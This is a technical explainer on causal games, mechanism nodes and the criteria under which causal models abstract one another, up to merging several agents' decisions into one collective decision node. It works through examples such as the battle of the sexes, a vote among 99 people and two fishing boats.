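# Causal abstraction of many agents' decision nodes into one collective decision node

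## What are causal games and mechanism nodes?

An analyst can describe a hiring committee as five people who each cast a vote, or as a single body that picks a candidate. The second description is shorter, but it is useful only if it still predicts correctly when someone intervenes, for example by changing the pay on offer or the voting rule. The question is when one decision variable can replace several in this way, exactly or approximately, and what information is lost.

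Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define collective agency behaviourally in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed is a good way to predict them, whether or not the members have a leader or share an objective. Their motive is AI safety, where several simple systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has alone, but the definitions also apply to voters and firms. They build on causal games, which are causal models that include decision-makers.

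### Equations, noise and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation for each variable, and noise. The equation has the form

V = f(parents of V, noise of V),

where the parents of V are the variables that influence it directly. An arrow from every parent to its child gives the graph of the model. Normally the graph has no loops, so anyone who has the noise values can compute all the other values in order. In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues use, each variable has its own noise term and the noise terms are independent of each other. A probability distribution over the noise then yields a probability distribution over everything else.

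A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. All other equations stay the same, so the intervention can affect only X and the variables that X influences. A soft intervention replaces the equation for X with a different rule, which may give X different parents.

Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose a man calls a tree doctor mainly when his tree looks sick. A neighbour who sees the doctor arrive has evidence that the tree is sick. If the neighbour sends the doctor herself, the visit is not evidence of sickness, because her intervention has cut the arrow from the tree's condition to the call.

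### Decisions, information and payoffs

The tree doctor example opens *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001), which has a fuller journal version with the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003). Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

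A multi-agent influence diagram represents such a situation with three kinds of variable. Chance variables, such as the sickness of the tree, have a probability distribution that depends on their parents. Decision variables have no distribution until an agent supplies one. Utility variables are real numbers computed from their parents, and an agent's total payoff is the sum of that agent's utility variables.

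Arrows into a decision come from its information parents, the variables whose values the agent knows when choosing. The tree's sickness is an information parent of Bob's call, but the poisoning is not. A missing arrow means that the agent doesn't know that variable's value, and the choice can depend only on what the agent has observed.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each of an agent's actions for every possible observation. An agent with several decision nodes needs one such rule for each, and "policy" then refers to the whole set. Each rule has the same form as the probability table of a chance variable, so once every agent has a policy, the diagram is an ordinary probabilistic model that can be used to compute each agent's expected utility.

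Two definitions follow from this. A policy πᵢ is a best response to the policies π₋ᵢ of the other agents if

E[Uᵢ | πᵢ, π₋ᵢ] ≥ E[Uᵢ | πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ]

for every alternative policy πᵢ′ open to agent i. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others. Nobody gains by being the only one to deviate.

Koller and Milch's diagrams describe probabilities, and the arrows between chance variables need not be causal. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) added a causal interpretation. In a causal game, the arrows must give correct predictions under intervention, whatever policies the agents adopt. A structural causal game also has explicit noise variables and deterministic equations, but the equations for the decisions are left unspecified. Specifying them turns the game into a structural causal model.

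### Why policies get nodes of their own

Alice's best policy depends on Bob's policy, because poisoning the tree achieves less, and may not be worth the trouble, if he would call the doctor at the first brown leaf. The diagram cannot show this dependence with an arrow, since Bob's call comes after the poisoning and cannot cause it.

Koller and Milch called such a dependence strategic relevance and gave a graphical test for it. The dependence can run in only one direction. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, and once he knows that, the poisoning makes no further difference to the tree's survival, so he can choose well without knowing Alice's policy on poison. When two agents move at the same time and each one's payoff depends on both moves, each policy is relevant to the other.

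Hammond and colleagues extended the idea from policies to everything else an agent might respond to, including payoffs and the probabilities of chance events. They add a mechanism node for every ordinary variable, and the node's value is the rule that generates the variable. Mechanism nodes are marked here with a tilde, so the value of D̃1 is the policy for decision D1, and the value of Ũ1 is the payoff function for utility U1. The ordinary variables are called object-level variables to distinguish them from mechanism nodes.

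Each mechanism node has an arrow to its own object-level variable. Other arrows run between mechanism nodes, including into the policies. For example, an arrow from Ũ1 to D̃1 means the first agent's choice of policy can change when the payoff function changes. A rationality relation specifies which policies the agent might pick for each setting of the other mechanism nodes. The usual relation is best response, but others are possible, such as one that allows any policy within a small amount of the best.

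These arrows often form a loop, because each agent's policy depends on the other's. One must then solve for the values together rather than compute them in order. A solution assigns a rule to every mechanism node so that all the relations hold at once. If all agents play best responses and each has a single decision, the solutions are the Nash equilibria. There may be several solutions, or none if an agent with more than one decision lacks perfect recall, meaning that it forgets earlier moves or information, and must randomise separately at each node.

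Jørgensen and colleagues make two changes to the formalism. First, they treat an agent's utility as a function of the object-level variables and do not require a node for it. They do this because two agents may care about the same thing, such as the number of bicycles in the world, with one wanting more and the other fewer. Their utility nodes would then be linked by logic rather than cause. Second, they govern each mechanism node by a function, which returns one policy, whereas Hammond and colleagues allow a relation, which may return many. The second change affects the worked game below.

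### Setting an action and changing a policy

With two layers, one can fix either what an agent does, by setting D1, or the rule the agent follows, by setting D̃1. In a game, the two interventions can have quite different results because other agents respond to rules.

Hammond and colleagues show this with a job-market game. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and chooses whether to go to university (D1). An automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to make an offer (D2). An offer is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

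In one group of equilibria, nobody goes to university, the firm hires everyone without a degree, and the worker gets 5. The firm never uses its policy for graduates, so it can set the probability q of hiring them anywhere from 0 to 1. Two other kinds of equilibrium give the worker 4 and 3.5.

Suppose someone forces the worker to attend university, written do(D1 = university), and the firm's hiring system doesn't know this when it settles its policy. In the equilibria where nobody would otherwise have gone, the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 1.5, where 1.5 is the average cost of studying. That is −1.5 if the firm rejects all graduates and 3.5 if it hires them all. Hammond and colleagues give these two values as the answer, but strictly they are the ends of a range, because q is free.

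Suppose instead that an intervention on D̃1 sets the worker's policy to "always attend", and the firm knows this. A degree now carries no information about temperament. Hiring a graduate is worth ½·3 − ½·2 = 0.5 to the firm on average, and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the firm hires. The worker gets 3.5, and this is the only possible outcome. The worker takes the same action in both cases, and the only difference is whether the firm can respond.

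A policy can also be one that no agent would choose. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. No equilibrium of the original game contains the lottery policy, so an observer might never see it, but the model still predicts what would happen under it.

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention on a mechanism "pre-policy" and an intervention on an object-level variable "post-policy". The terms refer to what the agents know when they choose their policies, not to the order of play. Hammond and colleagues assume that either all agents know of an intervention in advance or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) drops that restriction and lets each agent respond to only the interventions it can see. A model of a committee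 may well need this, since the chair can know of a new rule before the members do.

### The battle of the sexes

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the two layers with a standard coordination game. Two players each choose between the opera and a football match, without seeing the other's choice. Both would rather be together than apart, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

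| | Player 2: opera | Player 2: football |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The object level has four variables: the decisions D1 and D2, and the payoffs U1 and U2. Each decision has an arrow to each payoff. There is no arrow between D1 and D2 because neither player observes the other's decision.

Four mechanism nodes sit above them. The value of D̃1 is the probability p that player 1 chooses the opera, and the value of D̃2 is the probability q that player 2 does. To turn each probability into an action, the model draws a noise value between 0 and 1 for each player, and the action is "opera" if the noise is no greater than that player's probability. The values of Ũ1 and Ũ2 are the payoff functions in the table.

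Player 1's policy depends on player 1's payoffs and on player 2's policy, so D̃1 has arrows from Ũ1 and D̃2. Likewise, D̃2 has arrows from Ũ2 and D̃1, so the two policy nodes form a loop. There is no arrow from Ũ2 to D̃1, because if player 2's payoffs change but player 2's policy is held fixed, player 1 has no reason to change its own policy.

We find the solutions by comparing each player's two actions. Player 1's expected payoff is 2q from the opera and 1 − q from football, so the opera is better when 2q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/3. Player 1's best response is therefore p = 1 if q > 1/3 and p = 0 if q < 1/3. If q = 1/3, the two actions are equally good and every p is a best response.

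Player 2 expects a payoff of p from the opera and 2(1 − p) from football. The best response is therefore q = 1 when p > 2/3, q = 0 when p < 2/3, and any q when p = 2/3.

A solution must satisfy both conditions. If p = 1, player 2's best response is q = 1, and player 1's best response to that is p = 1, so this pair is a solution. The same reasoning works for p = 0 and q = 0. The only other solution is p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, where both players are indifferent.

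| Solution | p (player 1 picks opera) | q (player 2 picks opera) | Chance of being together | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the opera | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| Both at the football | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Mixed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/3, 2/3 |

In the mixed solution, each player is more likely to choose the event they prefer, and the players end up at different events more than half the time. Both do worse than in either of the other two solutions.

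The choice between functions and relations matters for the mixed solution. Best-response relations allow every p when q = 1/3 and every q when p = 2/3, so (2/3, 1/3) is always a solution. A function must return one value, so (2/3, 1/3) is a solution only if player 1's function returns 2/3 when q = 1/3 and player 2's returns 1/3 when p = 2/3. Otherwise, the model has only two solutions. Jørgensen and colleagues list three, which presupposes that the functions break ties this way.

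Either way, the game has several equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. The model therefore gives a set of probability distributions over the players' actions, one for each equilibrium. A question about the game can be answered separately for each equilibrium, or with a statement about what holds in every equilibrium or in at least one. Mechanised abstraction requires, among other things, that a model merging the two players into one decision-maker reproduce this set of distributions.

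Interventions can leave the set of solutions unchanged, shift it or shrink it. Suppose someone sends player 1 to the football after both players have settled their policies. Player 2's policy doesn't change, so the result depends on which solution the players had settled on. The expected payoffs for players 1 and 2 are 0 and 0 if both had planned on the opera, 1 and 2 if both had planned on football, and 2/3 and 4/3 in the mixed case. If instead player 1's policy becomes "always football" and player 2 knows it, player 2 goes to the football too. This is the only solution left, with payoffs of 1 and 2.

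A change in payoffs affects the policies in the loop less predictably. If player 1's payoff for being together at the football rises from 1 to 4, both pure solutions remain. In the mixed solution, player 1 is now indifferent when 2q = 4(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3, while p stays at 2/3 because player 2's payoffs have not changed. Intervening on player 1's payoffs therefore changes only player 2's policy in the mixed solution.

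## When is one causal model a faithful abstraction of another?

Merging two players into one decision-maker is a special case of replacing a detailed causal model with a coarser one. The tests for collective decision nodes build on the tests for this general problem, which involves no agents or payoffs.

Research on cholesterol shows how a coarse model can fail. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) attributes the conflict to the use of total cholesterol as a single variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. Raising the total therefore has no definite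 effect on heart disease, because two diets can raise it by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects.

Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn in *Abstracting Causal Models* against replacing variables X, Y and Z with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

### Two routes to the same prediction

A state of a model gives one value to every variable. The value mapping τ translates each low-level state into a high-level state, for example by adding up some of the values. Each model also has a list of allowed interventions, and the intervention mapping ω translates every allowed low-level intervention into an allowed high-level one. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

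τ(P_L[do(i)]) = P_H[do(ω(i))].

P_L[do(i)] is the probability distribution over low-level states after intervention i. The analyst can either intervene in the detailed model and then translate the results, which gives the left side, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model, which gives the right side. Both procedures must give the same distribution over high-level states.

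Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters, who vote for or against a proposition, and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement (A1 and A2), one for each vote (X1 to X99, where 1 means yes) and one for the total number of yes votes (T). The high-level model keeps the advertisement variables but replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 voters (G1, G2 and G3), and T with a variable T′ that records only whether the proposition won.

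At first, the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, and ω leaves these interventions unchanged. Suppose the campaign runs only the first advertisement, and 20, 15 and 18 voters in the three groups then vote yes. On the low-level route, the total is 53, and this state translates into group counts of 20, 15 and 18 and a win. On the high-level route, the same intervention must produce the same counts and a win. If the votes are random, both routes must give the same probability for each combination of group counts and outcome.

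The list of allowed interventions is part of the model, and a shorter list makes the test easier to pass. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs, where someone can remove the bulbs but has no access to the switch and no curtains to close. The model then needs to cover only four cases: removing neither bulb, only the first, only the second, or both.

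The map ω must also meet two conditions. First, every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that it can be carried out. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if intervention j does everything that i does and perhaps more, then ω(j) must do everything that ω(i) does.

One of their examples shows why order matters. Suppose X1 is always 1, X2 is random, and the high-level model keeps only their sum Y and a variable that depends on Y. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, so it can correspond to do(Y = 1). Setting both X1 and X2 to 0 makes the sum 0, so it can correspond to do(Y = 0). The equation holds in both cases. But in the low-level model, someone who has set X2 to 0 can then also set X1 to 0, while in the high-level model do(Y = 0) contradicts do(Y = 1). An analyst who reasons about interventions in sequence would get different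 answers from the two models.

### When averages and equilibria pass the test

Summing or averaging is not always a mistake. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a result for linear models in which n causes X1, ..., Xn influence m effects Y1, ..., Ym. If every cause has the same total influence a, added up over all the effects, then a model with only the two averages is an exact transformation. The interventions it covers set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. The high-level equation is

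average Y = (an/m) × average X + noise.

Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern's version, an/m, is the correct one.

For example, suppose raising X1 by 1 raises Y1 by 3 and Y2 by 1, while raising X2 by 1 raises each of Y1 and Y2 by 2. Each cause has a total influence of 4, so the coefficient is 4 × 2/2 = 4. Raising either cause by 1 raises the average cause by 0.5 and the average effect by 2, as the equation predicts. Cholesterol fails the condition that every cause has the same total influence, because LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease.

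Another of their results covers processes that reach equilibrium. Suppose two quantities each equal 1 plus half of the other's previous value. Both settle at 2. If someone holds the first at 0 permanently, the second settles at 1. A model of only the final values, with x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, gives the same answers, provided that every intervention holds a variable fixed for all time. This high-level model has a loop, because x and y depend on each other. The low-level model, which tracks the values over time, has none, because each value depends only on earlier ones. A loop in a high-level model can therefore summarise the equilibrium of a process that has no loops.

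Exact transformations also compose. If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an exact transformation of the third, so an analyst can simplify a model in stages.

### Why exact transformation is too permissive

Beckers and Halpern object that two models can satisfy the definition of exact transformation even if they have nothing in common. Suppose a deterministic model of the tides and one of an election both allow no intervention except doing nothing, and one noise setting in each has probability 1, so that each model has a single certain outcome. If τ maps every state of the tides to the election's certain outcome, the only prediction to compare matches, so the election model counts as an exact transformation of the tide model. The same construction works in the other direction, and for any two deterministic models.

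They respond with a series of stricter definitions. The mildest is the uniform transformation, which requires the match to hold whatever the low-level noise is like. For every distribution over the low-level noise, there must be a distribution over the high-level noise that makes the equation true. If the list of interventions is countable, this is equivalent to a condition without probabilities: some function τ_U translates low-level noise settings into high-level ones so that

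τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every noise setting u and every allowed intervention i. Here L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model reaches with noise u after intervention i, and H is the same for the high-level model. The two routes must now agree case by case, and not only on average.

A lamp example shows the difference between an exact and a uniform transformation. In the low-level model, the lamp is on exactly when the switch is on. In the high-level model, the lamp is always on. If the switch is certain to be on and nobody intervenes, both models predict the same thing, so the high-level model is an exact transformation where τ leaves every state unchanged. It is not a uniform transformation, because the high-level model cannot match the case where the switch is off.

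By Beckers and Halpern's own definition, the uniform test accepts their pair of unrelated models, although they say that it also rejects the pair. The mapping τ in that example sends every low-level state to the same outcome, and the high-level model can produce that outcome whatever the low-level noise is. The example fails only under a condition they add later, that τ must reach every high-level state.

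The uniform test has a further weakness, because the analyst can still choose ω freely. Beckers and Halpern compare two models of the variables X1 and X2, which can stand for the switch and lamp. In one model the switch controls the lamp, and in the other the two are causally unrelated. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting the switch in the first model and setting both switch and lamp to the same value in the second. If τ leaves states unchanged and ω translates "set the switch to on" as "set both to on", the predictions always match. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, even though the switch affects the lamp in only one of them.

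A high-level model can contain more detail than the low-level one. Beckers and Halpern add a variable X* to a model. When X* = 1, everything works as before, and when X* = 0, all the other variables follow arbitrary new equations. The mapping τ adds "X* = 1" to every state, and X* = 0 has probability zero under the high-level noise. The larger model then passes the uniform test as an "abstraction" of the smaller one, whatever the new equations are.

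### Deriving the intervention mapping from the value mapping

Beckers and Halpern's next definition, τ-abstraction, deals with both problems. The mapping τ must reach every high-level state, which rules out the extra variable X*, and the noise mapping τ_U must reach every high-level noise setting. The analyst no longer chooses ω, because τ determines it.

To find the counterpart of a low-level intervention do(X = x), one lists every low-level state in which X = x, with all other variables taking any values at all, and translates each state with τ. The counterpart is do(Y = y) if the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which Y = y:

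ω(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) if τ({low-level states with X = x}) = {high-level states with Y = y}.

At most one high-level intervention can satisfy this. If none does, the low-level intervention has no counterpart, and ω is undefined for it.

In the switch and lamp example, τ leaves every state as it is, so the intervention "set the switch to on" must translate into itself. This intervention turns on the lamp in one model but not in the other, so the two models are no longer wrongly matched.

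The same procedure shows which interventions make sense for the 99 voters. The table applies it to several of them.

| Low-level intervention | High-level states that remain possible | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All | Do nothing |
| Run the first advertisement | Those with A1 = 1 | Run the first advertisement |
| Make voter 3 vote yes | Those with G1 between 1 and 33 | None |
| Make voters 1 to 32 vote yes | Those with G1 equal to 32 or 33 | None |
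| Make 20 of voters 1 to 33 vote yes and the other 13 no | Those with G1 = 20 | Set G1 to 20 |
| Set the total T to 60 | Those where the proposition wins | Set T′ to "won" |

Making voter 3 vote yes rules out G1 = 0 but leaves every value from 1 to 33 possible. A hard intervention in the high-level model cannot express this, because it can only fix G1 at one value or leave it free to take any value from 0 to 33. Translating the intervention as "add one to G1" also fails, because that is right only if voter 3 was going to vote no, which cannot be determined from the group count.

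When an intervention fixes every vote in a group, its translation keeps only the number of yes votes, not who cast them. There are more than 573 million ways to choose 20 yes voters out of 33, and all of them correspond to setting G1 to 20. This doesn't matter because the result of the vote depends only on the counts. But suppose voter 3 had two votes and the proposition still needed 50 to pass. With group counts of 16, 17 and 16, it would pass if voter 3 was one of the 49 supporters and fail if not. The group counts would then have the same defect as total cholesterol, because the same counts could lead to different results.

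Beckers and Halpern assume that the members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, but the merger does not need this assumption. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) works through the example with a noise variable for each group that contains the noise of all its members. The high-level model then retains how each person would respond to each advertisement, and any division of the voters into groups passes the test. If the members of a group are similar, the analyst can describe the group's noise more simply.

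### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction lets the analyst leave awkward interventions off the list of allowed ones. Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction requires the list to include every low-level intervention that has a counterpart under ω, and every possible high-level intervention must be the counterpart of some low-level one. The relation then holds between the variables and equations of the two models and doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of interventions.

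This is a demanding standard, and some sensible coarse descriptions fail it. For example, a low-level model might describe an object's mass m, velocity v and height h, while a high-level model describes its kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of the two energies possible, because v and h can take any value. The rule for deriving ω therefore translates fixing the mass into doing nothing. But for an object with v = 1 and h = 1, a mass of 1 gives energies of 0.5 and 9.81, and a mass of 2 gives 1 and 19.62, so doing nothing in the high-level model would have to produce both results. The description is still a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions are to do nothing or to set all three variables together.

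High-level variables that overlap can cause the same trouble. Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples can be pictured as two alarms and three sensors. The first alarm sounds if sensor 1 or sensor 3 fires, and the second sounds if sensor 2 or sensor 3 fires. Switching off sensor 3 leaves all four combinations of alarms possible, so it too translates into doing nothing. Yet if each sensor fires independently with probability 1/2, both alarms stay silent with probability 1/8 before the change and 1/4 after it, and a high-level model with only the two alarms cannot match both probabilities.

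Overlap can also leave a high-level intervention with no low-level counterpart. Suppose a grid has 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, and the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Each number can range from 0 to 5,000, but the two halves share 2,500 pixels, so setting the first number to 5,000 forces the second to be at least 2,500. No intervention on pixels can fix the first number and leave the second completely free. An analyst can set both together, which is enough for a τ-abstraction but not for a strong τ-abstraction.

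Constructive abstraction is the strictest definition in the series. It is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into disjoint clusters, one for each high-level variable, with perhaps one more for variables that the high-level model ignores. The value mapping divides in the same way, as τ = (τ₁, ..., τₙ), and each part uses only the values in its own cluster. Each high-level variable therefore corresponds to a definite set of low-level variables, which strong abstraction does not guarantee.

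The voting example becomes constructive once the list of interventions includes all those with counterparts. Voters 1 to 33 form the cluster for G1, the next two groups form the clusters for G2 and G3, and T, A1 and A2 each form a cluster of one. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice, and they say that all the examples from Rubenstein and colleagues are constructive. A collective decision node also has this form, with the members' decisions as the cluster for the high-level variable D*.

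All these definitions require both pairs of routes to match exactly. Beckers and Halpern, like Rubenstein and colleagues, leave approximate versions to later work.

### Reformulations in category theory

More recent papers restate these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. In these papers, a causal model is a diagram of connected boxes. Each box is a mechanism that takes the values of a variable's parents and produces a value of the variable. An abstraction is a natural transformation, a family of translations between two models such that translating before a process gives the same result as translating after it.

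In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) apply this requirement to each high-level mechanism separately. Lorenz and Tull say that this definition needs a correction, and they show that the corrected version is stricter than constructive abstraction. Like constructive abstraction, it compares what whole models predict under interventions, but it also matches every high-level mechanism with a specific piece of the low-level diagram.

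Lorenz and Tull prove that, for deterministic models, a constructive abstraction passes the stricter test exactly when its clusters satisfy a condition on the low-level graph. For every high-level variable X, no low-level variable in another high-level variable's cluster may have a path to X's cluster that avoids the clusters of X's parents. The 99 voters satisfy this condition. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all interesting constructive abstractions do.

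Lorenz and Tull also translate interventions from the high-level model to the low-level one, whereas the usual approach starts with a particular low-level intervention and looks for its high-level counterpart. For example, "set G1" becomes "set voters 1 to 33", without naming any values. In this form, constructive abstraction requires the two models to agree for every choice of high-level variables to set and for all values of the corresponding low-level clusters. For cases where it is impossible to try all values, they describe a weaker test, interchange abstraction, which uses only values that the low-level model produces for some input.

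In the definitions so far, two low-level values can share a translation if they have the same effects. Englberger and Dhami add what they call an effect-focused abstraction, in which values can share a translation if their causes affect them in the same way. In the voting example, a group's count is then a sufficient summary if the advertisements change how many members vote yes but, for any given number, don't change which members those are likely to be.

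Suppose an advertisement doubles two voters' odds of voting yes, from 1:1 to 2:1 for the first and from 3:1 to 6:1 for the second, and they vote independently. If exactly one of them votes yes, the probability that it is the first voter is 1/4, with or without the advertisement. Beckers and Halpern's grouping would separate these two voters because their probabilities of voting yes differ, but the effect-focused version can group them together.

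### Are all strong abstractions constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured, but did not prove, that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. If they are right, requiring a strong abstraction also guarantees separate clusters.

Englberger and Dhami claim to have counterexamples from research on neural networks, where a concept may correspond to a direction in a space spanned by several variables rather than to any one variable or set of variables. In one, two concepts lie along perpendicular directions in a plane, but the directions do not line up with the two variables that define the plane. In another, three concepts share a plane.

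Englberger and Dhami do not check these examples against Beckers and Halpern's definition, and the examples seem to fail it under ordinary hard interventions. Suppose the low-level variables are A and B, and the high-level variables are A + B and A − B. Setting A to 1 still allows each high-level variable to take any value, but the two must now add up to 2. They are therefore neither fixed nor free, so the intervention has no high-level counterpart. The only low-level interventions with counterparts are doing nothing and setting both A and B. A strong abstraction also requires a low-level intervention that corresponds to setting A + B alone, and there is none. With three concepts in a plane, the three values cannot vary independently, so τ cannot reach every high-level state.

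The examples work better if the low-level model allows more than hard interventions. An intervention could then change A + B while leaving A − B at the value it would have had anyway, by altering the mechanisms of A and B together. Lorenz and Tull define strong abstraction in this broader way. They prove that reversibly re-encoding the low-level variables, as with A + B and A − B, and then applying a constructive abstraction always yields a strong abstraction in their sense. In the resulting abstraction, several high-level variables can depend on the same low-level variables, so a strong abstraction of this kind need not be constructive. Beckers and Halpern's conjecture concerns only hard interventions, so these examples do not refute it.

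## What must a merged model reproduce when the merged variables are decisions?

The tests so far assume that a fixed equation determines each variable. But agents may adopt new policies when payoffs or circumstances change. A model that merges their decisions must therefore predict both how the group would act under new conditions and the effects of each action.

Suppose two people each own a fishing boat. Each decides whether to go out (1) or stay in port (0), and we call these decisions D1 and D2. A boat that goes out brings back one tonne of fish, which sells at a price P of 2, 4 or 6. A trip costs the first owner 3 and the second owner 5. Both know the price when they choose a policy, and each goes out if the price is higher than the cost. An analyst replaces the two decisions with D*, the number of boats that go out.

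The price is now 6 and both boats go out. In the simplest merged model, D* equals 2 unless someone sets it to another value. This model gives the right catch at the current price, including after every forced action. For example, if the harbour master keeps either boat in port, D* is 1 and the catch is one tonne. But the model gives the wrong answer when the price falls.

| Price | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Boats out | D* fixed at 2 | D* maximises P × D* − C(D*) |
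|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | stays | stays | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | goes | stays | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | goes | goes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column comes from a better merged model, in which one decision-maker weighs sales against C, the lowest cost of sending out a given number of boats. C is 0 for no boats, 3 for one and 8 for two.

An analyst cannot distinguish the two merged models by forcing actions. An intervention such as do(D* = 1) deletes the rule for D*, so it cannot show that the rule is wrong. To test the rule, the analyst has to leave it in place and change something the owners respond to, such as the price. In a model with mechanism nodes, this means intervening on P̃, the rule that sets the price.

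### When does a node count as an agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues define agency for a single mechanism node in terms of a utility and a rationality relation. They use the same definition for low-level and high-level models.

The utility U is a function that assigns a number to every combination of values of the object-level variables. For the first boat owner, it is D1 × (P − 3). Because utilities are functions, not nodes, the high-level model can include a utility for D* without matching it to any low-level variable. The merged group's utility can differ from every member's. When Jørgensen and colleagues want to change people's preferences, as in their voting experiment, they add a utility node because interventions act on nodes.

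The rationality relation R gives a non-empty set R(c) of acceptable policies for each context c, where a context is a setting of the other mechanism nodes. For best response, R(c) contains every policy that maximises expected utility in that context.

A mechanism node is an agent with respect to R and U if its policy belongs to R(c) in every context c. This includes contexts that never occur in equilibrium, so to count as an agent, the first owner must respond well to prices nobody has yet seen and to any policy of the second owner.

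Whether a node is an agent in this sense depends on the utility and the relation. The first owner is a best-response agent for D1 × (P − 3), and also for twice that utility. She is not one for D1 × (P − 1), because maximizing that utility would mean going out at a price of 2. Any node is a best-response agent for a constant utility, since every policy is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also differs between at least two contexts.

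Oddly, the definition also counts a person with two decision nodes as two agents with the same utility. Whether those two agents can be merged is the same kind of question as whether two people can be.

Changing the relation can change the predicted behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. Jørgensen and colleagues define "first mover rationality", in which an agent has beliefs about who the other agents are and what they want, and chooses as if they will play best responses to its policy. Suppose both players in the battle of the sexes reason this way and have accurate beliefs about each other's payoffs. Player 1 picks the opera, expecting player 2 to follow, and player 2 picks football, expecting player 1 to follow. They go to different events and both get 0. No pair of mutual best responses in that game makes this outcome certain.

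### Translating variables and policies

To compare the two models, the analyst first specifies a variable alignment, which gives every high-level variable its own cluster of low-level variables, as in a constructive abstraction. In the boat example, the cluster for D* contains D1 and D2, and the cluster for the high-level price P* contains P. The high-level model cannot have a separate variable for whether the first owner went out, because D1 already belongs to D*. Some low-level variables may belong to no cluster, which lets Jørgensen and colleagues drop one agent from a two-part learning system called an actor-critic. Mechanism nodes are grouped in the same way as their object-level variables, so the cluster for D̃* contains D̃1 and D̃2.

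The value mapping for D* adds the two actions, τ(d1, d2) = d1 + d2, although the analyst could keep the pair instead. As with the vote counts, adding them is harmless only if nothing else in the high-level model depends on who went out.

An intervention mapping for D̃* translates pairs of policies into policies for D*, though it may be undefined for some pairs. It works only on whole clusters, so an intervention on D̃1 alone has no translation, and the merged model makes no prediction about it.

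The definitions don't derive ω from τ, but consistency limits which ω can go with a given τ. If someone makes the first owner go out and the second stay in port, one boat is out. So if ω maps this pair of policies at all, it must map it to a policy that sends out one boat. If each owner instead tosses a separate fair coin to decide, the merged policy must send out 0, 1 or 2 boats with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

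### Mechanised abstraction

Let M̃ be the system of equations for the low-level mechanism nodes, and let S(M̃; ỹ) be its set of solutions after an intervention ỹ has fixed some of those nodes. Every solution gives a probability distribution over the object-level variables V. The high-level model is a mechanised abstraction of the low-level one if

P_S(M̃; ỹ)(τ(V)) = P_S(M̃*; ω(ỹ))(V*)

for every intervention ỹ that ω translates. Each side is a set of distributions with one member for every distinct prediction. The analyst may intervene on any collection of clusters at once, or on none.

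In the boat example, the merged model must reproduce the number of boats the owners send out today when there is no intervention. When only P̃ changes, D* must respond to the new price as the owners would. The model with D* fixed at 2 fails this requirement. When someone sets both owners' policies, the merged model must match the number of boats and everything else in the high-level model that depends on it. This includes forced actions, because "always stay in port" is a policy.

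Comparing sets of solutions matters when a game has several equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, the two pure solutions always put the players at the same event. The mixed solution puts both at the opera with probability 2/9, both at the football with probability 2/9, each at their own favourite with probability 4/9, and each at the other's favourite with probability 1/9. If D* records where both players go, the merged model must produce all three distributions. If D* records only whether they are together, the two pure solutions translate to the same distribution, so the merged model needs only two, one in which the players are always together and one in which they are together with probability 4/9.

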